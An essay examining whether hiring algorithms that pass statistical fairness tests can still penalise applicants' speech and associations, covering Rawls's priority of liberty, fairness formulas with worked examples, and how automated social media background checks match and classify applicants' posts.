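# Statistically fair hiring algorithms that infringe freedom of speech and association

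## The claim that a fair hiring algorithm can still be unjust

Many employers use software to sort job applicants, and a branch of computer science studies how to keep that software from discriminating. Researchers in this field usually define a condition that a fair system should meet, such as ignoring an applicant's race or selecting men and women at the same rate, and then check systems against it. Some researchers have asked whether a system can meet such a condition and still wrong applicants. A system that passes its fairness test might still infringe applicants' freedom of speech and association by marking them down for what they write online or which groups they join.

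Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) illustrate the claim with an example in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*. An employer wants to hire without regard to disability, a protected characteristic (a trait on which the law forbids discrimination). The hiring system therefore does not receive disability as an input, but it does receive social media information, which the employer uses for background checks. The system can infer that applicants are likely to be disabled if they belong to groups connected with a disability or post about disability issues, and it can then lower their chances. This gives applicants a reason to avoid joining such groups or posting about such issues.

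The example is hypothetical and takes up two short paragraphs near the end of a paper that is mostly about which measure of fairness suits which kind of decision. Khan and colleagues do not name any employer or product that works this way.

A hiring system that infers disability from an applicant's posts or group memberships, and penalises it, also penalises people who are not disabled for their speech and associations. A man who joins an epilepsy group because his daughter has epilepsy leaves the same record as a member who has it himself. Similar errors occur with gender. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes work by Zachary Lipton and co-authors on a "gender-blind" algorithm that inferred gender from other data. It disadvantaged the applicants it classed as women, including men with long hair, and favoured women with short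 hair.

### What an automated decision system does in hiring

An automated decision system is software that makes or influences a decision about a person, here whether an applicant advances or gets the job. The definition includes influence because a human still signs off in most hiring. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, similarly define such a system as "a computational process that makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, as quoted by the law firm Fisher Phillips in *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems*. Employers use these systems in recruitment, hiring and promotion, according to the California Civil Rights Council (2025) in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*.

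*Responsible Data Management*, a 2022 article by Stoyanovich and other colleagues, defines automated decision systems more loosely, by four features. They process data about people, help make decisions that matter to people's lives and livelihoods, combine human and automated decision-making, and are designed to improve efficiency and, where applicable, equitable access to opportunity. The article's main example is the hiring "funnel", in which an employer finds candidates (sourcing), narrows them down (screening), interviews some and selects a few. Employers can use software at any of these stages. Under either definition, a program that only summarises an applicant's posts for a recruiter is an automated decision system if the summary helps determine who advances.

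### The argument in steps

Khan and colleagues state their argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Fairness is only one part of justice, so a fair system may still fail some other requirement of justice.
2. One such requirement is respect for basic rights and liberties. In the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls it ranks above equality of opportunity, so nobody may promote equal opportunity by encroaching on a basic liberty.
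3. Disability is a matter of luck and irrelevant to an applicant's merit. A fair hiring system therefore leaves it out of explicit consideration.
4. Other data can still carry the information. A group membership or a post can serve as a proxy, a recorded fact from which an unrecorded trait can be inferred.
5. A system without access to applicants' disability status can therefore still discriminate on inferred disability.
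6. That gives people an incentive not to join the groups or speak about the topics from which the system draws the inference.
7. Such a system could satisfy some conception of fairness as equality of opportunity and yet be unjust, because it violates applicants' freedom of speech and freedom of association.

Some steps are better supported than others. Computer scientists had shown step 4 before 2021, and Khan and colleagues cite several experiments in which classifiers reconstructed a protected characteristic from the remaining data. The move from step 6 to step 7 has no such support. An incentive to keep quiet is weaker than a ban on speaking, and the paper gives no argument for treating the incentive as a violation as a ban would be.

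### Formal and fair equality of opportunity

What "fair" means in step 7 depends on which idea of equal opportunity the system satisfies. Formal equality of opportunity requires that positions go to applicants based only on their relevant qualifications, however they acquired them. Philosophers often illustrate the limits of this idea with Bernard Williams's warrior society. Any child there may compete to become a warrior, so the contest is formally fair, but only warriors' children get the food and training needed to win.

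Rawls's answer to that problem is fair equality of opportunity. In *A Theory of Justice*, he requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. This requirement applies mostly to schools and the distribution of wealth. Khan and colleagues observe that by the time a hiring system scores an application, it is too late to improve the applicant's upbringing.

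Software designers have turned both ideas into tests. The usual test for the formal idea is fairness through blindness, in which the system does not receive the protected characteristic as an input. For Rawls's principle, the 2021 paper lists two popular tests, both of which compare how often a system selects members of different groups. These tests rest on the assumption that talent and motivation are spread evenly across the groups. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) cautions that equality of opportunity involves more than such measures typically capture.

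Judged by these tests, the disability example shows less than Khan and colleagues claim. They present a system that is "(statistically) fair" and unjust, but the only condition it clearly meets is blindness, a rule about inputs that involves no statistics. If the system rejects applicants it classifies as disabled, it may well select disabled people less often than others and so fail a comparison of selection rates. It also falls short of formal equality of opportunity in the full sense, since a prediction about someone's disability is not a qualification. A stronger example would be a system that selects disabled and non-disabled applicants at equal rates but still penalises people for their posts.

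### Rawls's two principles and the priority of liberty

Steps 2 and 7 borrow from Rawls, whose theory starts from a thought experiment. People choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or convictions. Rawls argued that they would settle on two principles. He revised the wording several times, and Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, gives a later version:

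- Everyone has an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", compatible with the same scheme for all.
- Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

Rawls defines the basic liberties by a list. He did not think that liberty in general had special standing, and he warned that a longer list would weaken the protection of the most important liberties. In *A Theory of Justice* the list includes the vote, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom of thought, personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The list in his 1981 lecture explicitly includes freedom of association, and it covers political speech because freedom of thought and the political liberties require it. Khan and colleagues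 cite only the earlier book, but the lecture gives firmer support to the part of their conclusion about association.

Rawls counted freedom of association as a basic liberty because liberty of conscience is worth little to people who cannot meet others of the same mind. The two, he wrote, "go in tandem". He valued free speech mainly because citizens need it to judge whether their institutions are just. That reason clearly covers a post about how the state treats disabled people, but it is less clear whether it covers a post about a bad night's sleep. Rawls also did not protect all speech equally. For example, he gave no special protection to the defamation of private persons.

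The priority of liberty ranks Rawls's first principle above his second. Pomona College's course handout *Rawls on Liberty* (2015) quotes his rule that "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". Taylor, in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, quotes the revised edition, where the rule covers "the basic liberties", making clear that only the listed freedoms have this priority. Gains in wealth, efficiency or opportunity cannot justify the loss of a basic liberty. In the lecture, Rawls adds that this holds even when the people who gain are the ones whose liberty is restricted.

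Rawls had in mind people who give up certain political rights because the economic return is large and they would have had little influence on policy anyway. His priority rule forbids a society to arrange such an exchange. An applicant who deletes an account to improve the odds of getting a job makes a similar exchange privately, which is presumably why Khan and colleagues thought the rule fit.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the rule would be worst for a person near the bottom of the economic scale who would gladly give up political liberties for more material comfort but is not allowed to. Many job-seekers might likewise give up some freedom over what they post in exchange for a job. Rawls replied in the lecture that the priority of the basic liberties rests on a conception of citizens as free and equal persons, not on what would best serve their interests. Someone who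 rejects that conception has little reason to accept step 2.

The rule applies only in societies whose conditions allow people to exercise the liberties effectively. It permits regulating a liberty, as when a chair decides who speaks next, so long as the liberty's "central range of application" stays intact. It does not permit restricting one, and Rawls's examples of restriction are prohibitions on arguing for certain doctrines or discussing certain facts. A hiring penalty that depends on the topic of a post looks more like a restriction than like a chair's ruling, but it is not a prohibition. Rawls also wrote his principles for a society's main institutions, so applying them to a single employer requires further argument.

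The priority rule settles conflicts in which someone promotes opportunity at the expense of liberty. The disability example involves no such conflict, because hiding disability from the system does not suppress anyone's speech. The possible infringement comes from the social media data, which the employer could drop without making the system any less blind to disability. The example therefore needs only a liberty requirement of justice that is separate from the opportunity requirement. The priority rule would matter if the employer defended the social media check by saying that it produced better hires or widened opportunity. On Rawls's view, neither defense could excuse infringing a basic liberty.

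### What the 2022 paper kept

When the three returned to the subject a year later, in 2022, they kept Rawls's principles and their order, along with the statement that nobody may infringe basic rights while bringing about fair equality of opportunity. They left out the disability example and the conclusion about speech and association, without retracting either or explaining the omission.

Some of the 2022 paper's other changes support the earlier argument. In 2021 Khan and colleagues had praised "Ban the Box", an American campaign to stop employers asking about criminal records on application forms, as a powerful example of blindness in practice. In 2022 they report field research by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr which found that the policy backfired. Employers who could not see individual records guessed at them from applicants' group membership, which hurt young black men with no record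 and helped white applicants who had one. Khan and colleagues now write that blindness is "often too weak to enhance fairness". The finding repeats steps 3 to 5, with human recruiters making the inference.

Other changes make the argument harder to state. The 2022 paper denies that the common statistical tests express Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. It matches one of them, equalized odds, to a modest extension of formal equality of opportunity that corrects for a test's known errors about particular groups. If that is right, passing these tests does not satisfy Rawls's opportunity principle, and nobody can say that the hiring case meets his second principle but breaks his first. The vaguer 2021 wording, "some conception of fairness", still works. Khan and colleagues also write that it is unclear how to apply Rawls's principles, as currently understood, to single decisions of the kind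 that algorithms make. They were discussing opportunity, but a single hiring decision raises the same difficulty for liberty.

### Three questions that the argument runs together

Step 7 contains claims of different kinds, and someone could accept one of them while rejecting the others.

Whether a system can pass the fairness tests while penalising speech or association depends on which quantities each test compares, and on whether a penalty for an online post can leave them unchanged.

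Only evidence about real employers and applicants can show whether this screening happens and whether it changes what people say and join. Each question needs its own evidence, because applicants who never learn of a check may lose jobs to it without changing what they post. Rumours of screening could also make people say less even if no employer ever looks them up. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people hold back from lawful speech or association because they fear the consequences.

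Whether the penalty violates a basic liberty is a moral question that no experiment will settle. People lose jobs for many reasons that harm them without violating their rights, so a defender of step 7 has to explain why losing a job over a post or a membership is different when a private firm makes the decision.

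## What statistical fairness tests measure and what they miss

Most fairness tests for hiring systems use only three facts about each applicant: their demographic group, whether they were qualified, and whether the system selected them. The tests leave out applicants' posts and memberships, so a system can penalise both heavily without changing any of the numbers the tests compare.

### The tests as formulas

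The variable $A$ is 1 for a disabled applicant and 0 for a non-disabled one, $Y$ is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one, and $\hat{Y}$ is 1 if the system selects the applicant. $X$ is the data the system receives. The expression $\Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1\}$, for example, is the share of disabled applicants whom the system selects.

Fairness through blindness makes the decision some function of $X$, with $A$ left out of $X$:

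$$\hat{Y} = f(X), \qquad A \notin X$$

*Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023) calls this definition "fairness through unawareness" and describes it as the simplest definition of fairness. The definition places no condition on the resulting decisions.

Demographic parity does. It requires the system to select the same share of each group:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1\}$$

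*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists other names for the same formula: statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. The formula doesn't take qualifications into account. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a system could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still satisfy parity, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This can happen without bad intent if the designer has little training data on one group.

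Their own proposal, equalized odds, brings qualifications in:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y\}, \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

The formula compares how often the system selects applicants from each group, among qualified applicants when $y = 1$ and among unqualified applicants when $y = 0$. A perfectly accurate system always passes this test, but it can fail demographic parity if one group has a larger share of qualified applicants than the other.

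Equal precision turns the comparison around. It starts from the people selected and compares how many of them were qualified:

$$\Pr\{Y = 1 \mid \hat{Y} = 1, A = 0\} = \Pr\{Y = 1 \mid \hat{Y} = 1, A = 1\}$$

Hardt and colleagues use a stricter version, which also requires that the rejected applicants in each group include the same share of qualified people.

The American four-fifths rule divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the higher rate, here the non-disabled:

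$$\frac{\Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1\}}{\Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0\}} \geq 0.8$$

The rule is a looser version of demographic parity that tolerates a gap of up to a fifth. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies use to identify hiring procedures that disadvantage a group. The guidelines do not cover disability, so applying the ratio to disability here is only an illustration. The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that this opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability for unequal effects. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),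 which enforces the statute, also wants to withdraw its interpretation. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reports that the final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

If the groups contain different shares of qualified people, in virtually all cases no system can pass all of these tests together. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* starts from this mathematical result. The examples below avoid the complication by using two equally qualified groups.

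$Y$ is also hard to measure in hiring, because an employer does not learn how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Designers often use human ratings instead, but *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) warns that these carry the raters' biases. If past recruiters marked applicants down for what they posted online, the data will record those applicants as unqualified, and equalized odds will count their rejection as correct. The examples below assume that $Y$ is accurate, which favors the tests.

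### Why systems with different reasons can score the same

Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if its result depends only on the joint distribution of $A$, $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$, or of $A$, $Y$ and a score $R$ that ranks people. All the tests above are oblivious except blindness, which an auditor can check only by looking at the inputs. With two groups and yes-or-no values for $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$, the joint distribution consists of eight counts, such as the number of qualified disabled applicants whom the system rejected. Two systems with the same eight counts get the same result on every oblivious test, even if they based their decisions on different things.

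Hardt and colleagues prove that no oblivious test can expose the difference, even when applied to the full range of scores, by constructing two imaginary worlds. Each world has two equally large groups, coded $A = 1$ and $A = -1$, and an outcome that is either good ($Y = 1$) or bad ($Y = -1$).

In the first world, group membership changes the odds of a good outcome:

$$\Pr\{Y = y \mid A = a\} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ay}}$$

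About 88% of one group and 12% of the other do well. The scorer also has a record of each person's conduct, such as a driving record, equal to $Y$ plus random noise. The most accurate score is the record plus $A$, so everyone gains or loses a point for their group, or for a stand-in such as the language they speak at home.

In the second world the outcome depends only on a person's income, and one group tends to earn more. The most accurate score is income alone.

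Hardt and colleagues then choose the incomes in the second world so that the scores match those in the first. In the first world, the scores within group $a$ form two bell curves, centred on $a + 1$ for people who do well and $a - 1$ for people who do badly. Incomes in the second world have the same distribution within each group, and the chance of a good outcome rises with income exactly as it rises with the score in the first. Group, outcome and score therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so any oblivious test must pass both scorers or fail both, even though only one of them profiles people by group.

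Two employers' hiring algorithms could produce identical audit figures yet need different changes. One might deduct points for posts that mark an applicant as disabled. The other might score only a skills test on which disabled applicants do worse because the equipment does not suit them.

Hardt and colleagues deliberately accepted this limit. Companies often don't publish their formulas or training data, so outsiders can check only the results. To go further, an auditor has to interpret individual features or make causal assumptions about them, which Hardt and colleagues wanted to avoid. Any objection to a penalty for speech requires that kind of interpretation, because someone has to decide that a post about epilepsy is not a legitimate reason to reject an applicant. Hardt and colleagues also write that passing an oblivious test is not conclusive "proof of fairness" and that failing one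 does not prove unfairness.

### The disability example under each test

Khan and colleagues (2021) gave an example, without numbers, of a system that infers disability from social media. Suppose 1,000 disabled and 1,000 non-disabled people apply, and 500 in each group are qualified. The system never hires an unqualified applicant. It is not told who is disabled, and it applies the same cut-off score to everyone. Of the qualified disabled applicants, 200 have posted about disability. For simplicity, no non-disabled applicant has.

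Suppose the system hires 60% of qualified applicants who have no such posts and 10% of those who do. It then hires 300 non-disabled applicants. Among disabled applicants, it hires 180 of the 300 who did not post and 20 of the 200 who did, for a total of 200.

This system passes the blindness test. It fails demographic parity because it selects 20% of disabled applicants and 30% of non-disabled ones, a ratio of 0.67, well under four-fifths. It also fails equalized odds because it hires 40% of qualified disabled applicants and 60% of qualified non-disabled ones. It satisfies equal precision because everyone it hires is qualified, but it fails the stricter version, which also compares rejected applicants, because 37.5% of the disabled applicants it rejects are qualified, against 28.6% of the others.

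The ordinary tests would therefore probably catch the 2021 example, although the four-fifths rule is a weaker safeguard than the exact comparisons. If only 100 of the qualified disabled applicants had posted, the system would have hired 250 disabled people, and the ratio would have been 0.83. The employer would have passed the four-fifths rule, even though each person who posted would still have seen their chance of being hired drop from 60% to 10%.

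The example also fails a second test, which Khan and colleagues derive from formal equality of opportunity. This test requires a selection process to be equally accurate for members of different groups. By that standard, their system is unfair as well as unjust.

Ignoring a protected characteristic, without any other fairness condition, costs a decision-maker little money. Hardt and colleagues found this when they applied several fairness conditions to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected characteristic. They modelled a lender who makes money on any group of borrowers of whom at least 82% do not default. A lender who ignored race and used one cut-off kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, black people found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people. The lender kept 80.2% of the maximum profit under equalized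 odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

### A system that passes and still penalises speech

An employer whose system fails a test of selection rates can correct the rates without changing the social media check. Hardt and colleagues describe a method that keeps the score $R$ and gives each group $A$ its own cut-off $t_A$, so that $\hat{Y} = 1$ if $R > t_A$. In the example, the employer lowers the cut-off for disabled applicants, which helps both those who posted and those who did not, until the system hires 300 of them. Say it hires 240 of the 300 who did not post (80%) and 60 of the 200 who did (30%). The cut-off for non-disabled applicants does not change. If every unqualified applicant scores below both cut-offs, the system still hires none of them.

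| Quantity | Disabled | Non-disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, out of all applicants | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Hired, out of qualified applicants | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Hired, out of unqualified applicants | 0 of 500 (0%) | 0 of 500 (0%) |
| Qualified, out of those hired | 300 of 300 (100%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| Qualified, out of those rejected | 200 of 700 (28.6%) | 200 of 700 (28.6%) |

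The first row shows demographic parity, with a selection-rate ratio of exactly 1. The second and third rows together show equalized odds, and the last two show equal precision in its stricter form. The algorithm passes every oblivious test.

To express what the tests leave out, define the speech or association penalty as the fall in an applicant's chance of selection caused by a post or membership, with qualifications $q$ unchanged:

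$$\Delta = \Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid q, \text{no post}\} - \Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid q, \text{post}\}$$

Here $\Delta = 80\% - 30\% = 50$ percentage points. By definition, $\Delta$ compares what would happen to the same applicant with and without the post. The difference in hiring rates equals $\Delta$ only if applicants who posted resemble the rest in every other way that affects the decision. This holds by assumption in the example but is seldom guaranteed in real data.

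Before the repair, $\Delta$ was $60\% - 10\%$, also 50 points. The new cut-off removed every difference between the groups but left the penalty for posting unchanged. Among qualified applicants, disabled people who do not post now have a better chance of being hired than non-disabled people, while disabled people who post have half the chance that non-disabled people have. If the system had hired those who posted at the same 80% rate as those who did not, 100 more of them would have got jobs.

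Separate cut-offs break blindness, because the system has to know who is disabled to apply the right one. A designer can get around this by using the protected characteristic during training and leaving it out of the finished product. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) reports that such systems discriminate among members of the same group when other features partly reveal the group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a system that reaches parity between men and women by favouring applicants from research fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from fields with more men, such as machine learning. The correction is meant to help women, but it puts women in machine learning at a disadvantage.

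A blind hiring system could produce the figures in the table in a similar way, by raising scores for some other feature that is common among disabled applicants who do not post, perhaps a gap in their employment history. But training for parity would tend to remove the penalty on posts about disability, since those posts also indicate that an applicant is disabled, and raising scores for them is an easy way to increase the group's selection rate. The penalty would be more likely to remain if an outside firm ran the social media check and the employer could adjust only the rest of the system. A blind system therefore needs more specific conditions to produce this pattern than a system with separate cut-offs does.

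*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had already shown that parity between groups can coexist with "blatantly unfair" treatment of individuals. It proposed a condition on pairs of people instead. If two applicants are a distance $d$ apart for the purposes of the job, on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of selection may differ by at most $d$. In the example, two equally qualified disabled applicants, one with a post about disability and one without, have chances that differ by $\Delta = 0.5$. The system breaks the condition unless somebody has decided that such a post puts two applicants at least 0.5 apart.

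The outcome then depends on who sets the distances between applicants. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object that treating like cases alike is an empty principle until someone says which cases are alike. This is a good objection where speech is concerned. An employer who believes that a post shows poor judgement will call the two applicants different, and the condition then permits the penalty. Dwork and colleagues concede that finding a suitable measure is among the hardest parts of their approach, and suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one.

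### Even penalties and unrecorded traits

The system can also pass if the penalty falls equally on every group, without a correction that favours some disabled applicants over others. Suppose it marks people down for criticising a former employer online, and 100 of the 500 qualified applicants in each group have done so. It hires 20 of those 100 and 280 of the other 400, or 300 from each group. $\Delta$ is $70\% - 20\%$, again 50 points. The system applies one cut-off to everybody and needs no information about who is disabled, so it also passes the blindness test.

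This system's eight counts match those of the system with separate cut-offs, and those of a system that ignores social media and hires 60% of qualified applicants by lottery. An auditor who knows only each applicant's group, whether they were qualified and whether they were hired cannot tell the three systems apart.

Features unrelated to the job can already affect scores in real hiring products. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites a test of Retorio, which scores applicants from video. Retorio gave the same recording a much higher score after the testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A bookshelf is not speech, but if every group owns bookshelves at the same rate, comparing groups will not reveal the effect.

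An algorithm can also penalise people for a trait that no audit records, such as membership of a political party or a trade union. The formulas would reveal the gap if an auditor set $A = 1$ for union members, but auditors take their groups mostly from discrimination law. Fabris and colleagues list age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation as examples of the attributes that matter in hiring, but do not mention party or union membership. Official American data are narrower still. The annual workforce reports that employers file with the government summarise employees' race and sex, and in July the EEOC (2026) voted to propose ending even those reports.

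The penalty for union members will appear as a gap between the recorded groups only if members are more common in one of them, and even then only in part. An employer could fix this by recording who belongs to a union, but the resulting list would make the penalty easier to impose, and many members would reasonably refuse to be on it. Penalties for speech are even harder to test for, because nobody can list in advance all the topics a system might penalise people for discussing.

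An employer who wants to penalise speech could deliberately choose among these routes. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns of "masking", which means gaming a fairness test to hide discrimination. The paper says this is particularly easy with demographic parity, because the employer only has to reach the right percentage and can pick whichever members of the group it likes.

### The reply that the tests were never meant to cover liberties

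A computer scientist could fairly object that none of these tests was designed to protect free speech. Hardt and colleagues present theirs as a criterion for discrimination against "a specified sensitive attribute". Poe and El Mestari argue that the whole field has a single conception of fairness, in which groups should have similar outcomes where the similarity benefits the less privileged one. A test of that sort works if it finds gaps between groups, and failing to detect a penalty on speech is no more a defect than failing to detect a minimum wage violation.

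The reply is right about penalties that fall evenly on every group. Anyone who makes it also accepts the weaker half of Khan and colleagues' conclusion, that a system can pass a fairness test and still be unjust. Narayanan distinguishes two complaints a person might have about an algorithm: that it treated them worse than others, and that it denied them something owed to everyone. His example is COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, which became notorious because its rate of false alarms was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. He asks whether the tool would have been just without the racial gap, given that it helps courts detain people for crimes they have not committed. An applicant who thinks that employers owe everyone freedom from penalties for lawful speech has the same sort of complaint, and showing that other groups fared equally badly does not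 answer it. According to Narayanan, vendors of hiring software reassure clients by pointing out that their products have passed bias audits, but anyone who makes the reply has to admit that this reassurance does not extend to speech.

The reply is much less convincing for the 200 disabled applicants who posted about disability. The system marks them down for posts that identify them as disabled, and the tests are supposed to detect disability discrimination. They miss it because gains for other disabled applicants offset these losses in the group's total. Dwork and colleagues foresaw this problem and listed doing business with the "wrong" subset of a protected group among the discriminatory practices their definition was meant to prevent.

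## How an automated social media check turns posts into a report

A social media background check is a review of an applicant's online activity for an employer, and software now does most of the searching and reading. Fama and Ferretly, which sell these checks, describe the process on their websites. According to Fama's *FAQ*, the firm confirms which profiles belong to the applicant, collects public content, runs it through an AI classifier, has analysts review the results, and sends the employer a report.

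Suppose Martin, the father who joined an epilepsy group because of his daughter, applies for a job in a bank's call centre. He uses his own name on LinkedIn and X, and a pseudonym on Reddit, where he swaps advice with other parents. On X he follows an epilepsy charity and argues with politicians about disability benefits. He once posted a photo of his daughter's pill box, and once quoted a stranger's insult about disabled children to condemn it.

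Until recently, few employers would have paid to check applicants for a job like this. Ferretly's chief executive, Darrin Lipscomb, told the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that the firm used to reserve deep checks for senior roles, but some clients now run them on every customer-facing hire. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm that summarised the article, says its own clients now routinely discuss applicants' online presence even for warehouse and call-centre jobs. Ferretly's checks start at $29 each. According to Fama's *Our Product*, the company's software connects to 95% of background-check firms worldwide, so an employer can add a social media check to the checks it already buys.

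The total number of checks is hard to establish. The Cyprus Mail reported in 2026 that Fama has delivered more than 45 million reports to over 3,600 customers. But Fama (2023) announced "more than 45MM reports" in April 2023, when it had nearly 1,200 customers. Either the figure is more than three years old or the company has changed how it counts.

### Matching accounts to the applicant

The check starts with the information an employer has about an applicant. A Ferretly customer can upload a résumé, an identity document, a photo or a LinkedIn profile. The software searches an index of a billion profiles and scores each possible match against the applicant's name, photo and other identifiers. It keeps the strong matches and sends the rest to the customer to confirm. Fama requires at least three unique identifiers before it accepts a profile.

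Mistakes at this step attach a stranger's posts to the applicant. People share names, copy each other's photos and set up accounts to impersonate others. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ferretly generally alerts an employer once it is at least 70% confident that material belongs to the applicant. If that confidence is accurate, then of 1,000 matches reported at exactly 70%,

$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.70) = 300$$

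belong to someone else.

4 Corner Resources's estimate that roughly 3 in 10 flags could point at the wrong person is too high if the match scores are accurate, because 70% is the minimum score and many matches will score higher. If 1,000 matches were spread evenly between 70% and 100%, their average score would be 85% and about 150 would be wrong. Both estimates depend on the scores being accurate, which means, for example, that 70% of the matches given a score of 70% are right. Ferretly's product page reports no test of this.

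The chance of an error also grows with each account added. If a check attaches three accounts to Martin, each with a 70% chance of being his, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are his is $0.7^3$, or 34%. There is then about a two-in-three chance that his file includes at least one stranger's account.

Most wrong matches do no harm, because most strangers have posted nothing that the check would flag. Fama flagged something in 6.45% of its screenings in 2025. At that rate, about 19 of the 300 wrong matches would put a stranger's misconduct in an applicant's report. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two firms, but 19 in every 1,000 is a lot for a check that an employer might run on every applicant.

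### Linking accounts that carry no name

Martin's Reddit account does not show his name, but the check may still include it. People reuse usernames, photos and biographical details, and each of these can connect an anonymous account to a named one. Facial recognition can match the profile picture on an anonymous OnlyFans account to a photo elsewhere online.

Language models can make the connection from the text alone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose 338 people whose forum pages linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the results against each person's real identity. A model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and personal links from the summary but kept details such as employers and interests. They then gave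 the summary to an AI agent with web search and asked it to identify the person.

The agent identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. It declined to answer for nearly all the others. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues caution that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity. They expect the agent to identify a smaller share of ordinary users but see no reason to expect more wrong guesses. Even if they are right, a larger share of the agent's answers would be wrong. If it still named the wrong person in 25 of 338 attempts but the right person in only 50, a third of its answers would be wrong.

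Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on people who had not identified themselves, using published interviews with scientists from which the publisher had removed some details. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists they tested. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, although they could not fully confirm this.

In a separate test without web search, a fixed procedure matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. One model extracted clues from the posts, a search found profiles with similar content, and another model compared the best candidates and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of answers were right, the procedure found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. At the same accuracy, it found only 2.8% of the true matches between Reddit users' accounts in different film communities,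 where people reveal less about themselves.

Fama and Ferretly describe matching people by identifiers, and neither mentions matching them by the content of their posts. But if Martin's Reddit posts mention his town, his last employer and his daughter's age, a determined employer could probably match them to him for a few dollars.

### Collecting posts, images and likes

Once the candidate's accounts are identified, the software collects their contents. Fama searches more than 10,000 public sources, including forums, blogs and news sites. Ferretly collects likes, replies, shares and reposts as well as original posts. Phyllo offers, in *Smarter Social Media Screening with deeper insights*, to go back 20 years and screen up to 3,000 items per platform.

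The check picks up an applicant's associations from likes and follows. Global Background Screening, a smaller vendor, tells applicants that employers tend to look at "likes, posts and groups you're following". A record that Martin follows the epilepsy charity does not show why he follows it. Likes are just as ambiguous, because people use them to bookmark things or to be polite to friends.

Most of what the software collects is unrelated to misconduct, and employers may not lawfully consider some of it. *Addressing Hiring Biases with Social Media Screening* cites a review of 266 American job seekers' Facebook pages that found religious affiliation on 41% of the pages, political views on 21% and disabilities on 7%. Public profiles can also reveal union activity, according to MTAS's *Social Media and ADA / GINA*, which is guidance for Tennessee cities.

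The vendors say they read only public material, so an applicant can keep an account out of the check by making it private, but screenshots and archived copies of old posts may remain public. Removing everything can also arouse suspicion, since at least one firm is developing software to flag applicants with unusually little online history.

### Sorting posts into risk categories

The next step reduces thousands of items to a few. A classifier gives each post a confidence score for each category of behaviour, and the system flags the post if any score is high enough. If $s_k(x)$ is the score of post $x$ in category $k$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the system flags $x$ when

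$$\max_k s_k(x) > \tau$$

and labels it with the highest-scoring category. In an example from Ferretly's *Behavioral Attributes*, a post scores 65% for disparaging language and 73% for prejudice, so the report shows it as prejudice. A lower threshold catches more real misconduct but also flags more innocent posts.

Ferretly has 13 categories. Some, such as threats, describe conduct that would worry almost any employer. Others are much broader, including profanity, weapons in images and any mention of drugs or alcohol. Employers can add up to 500 keywords of their own.

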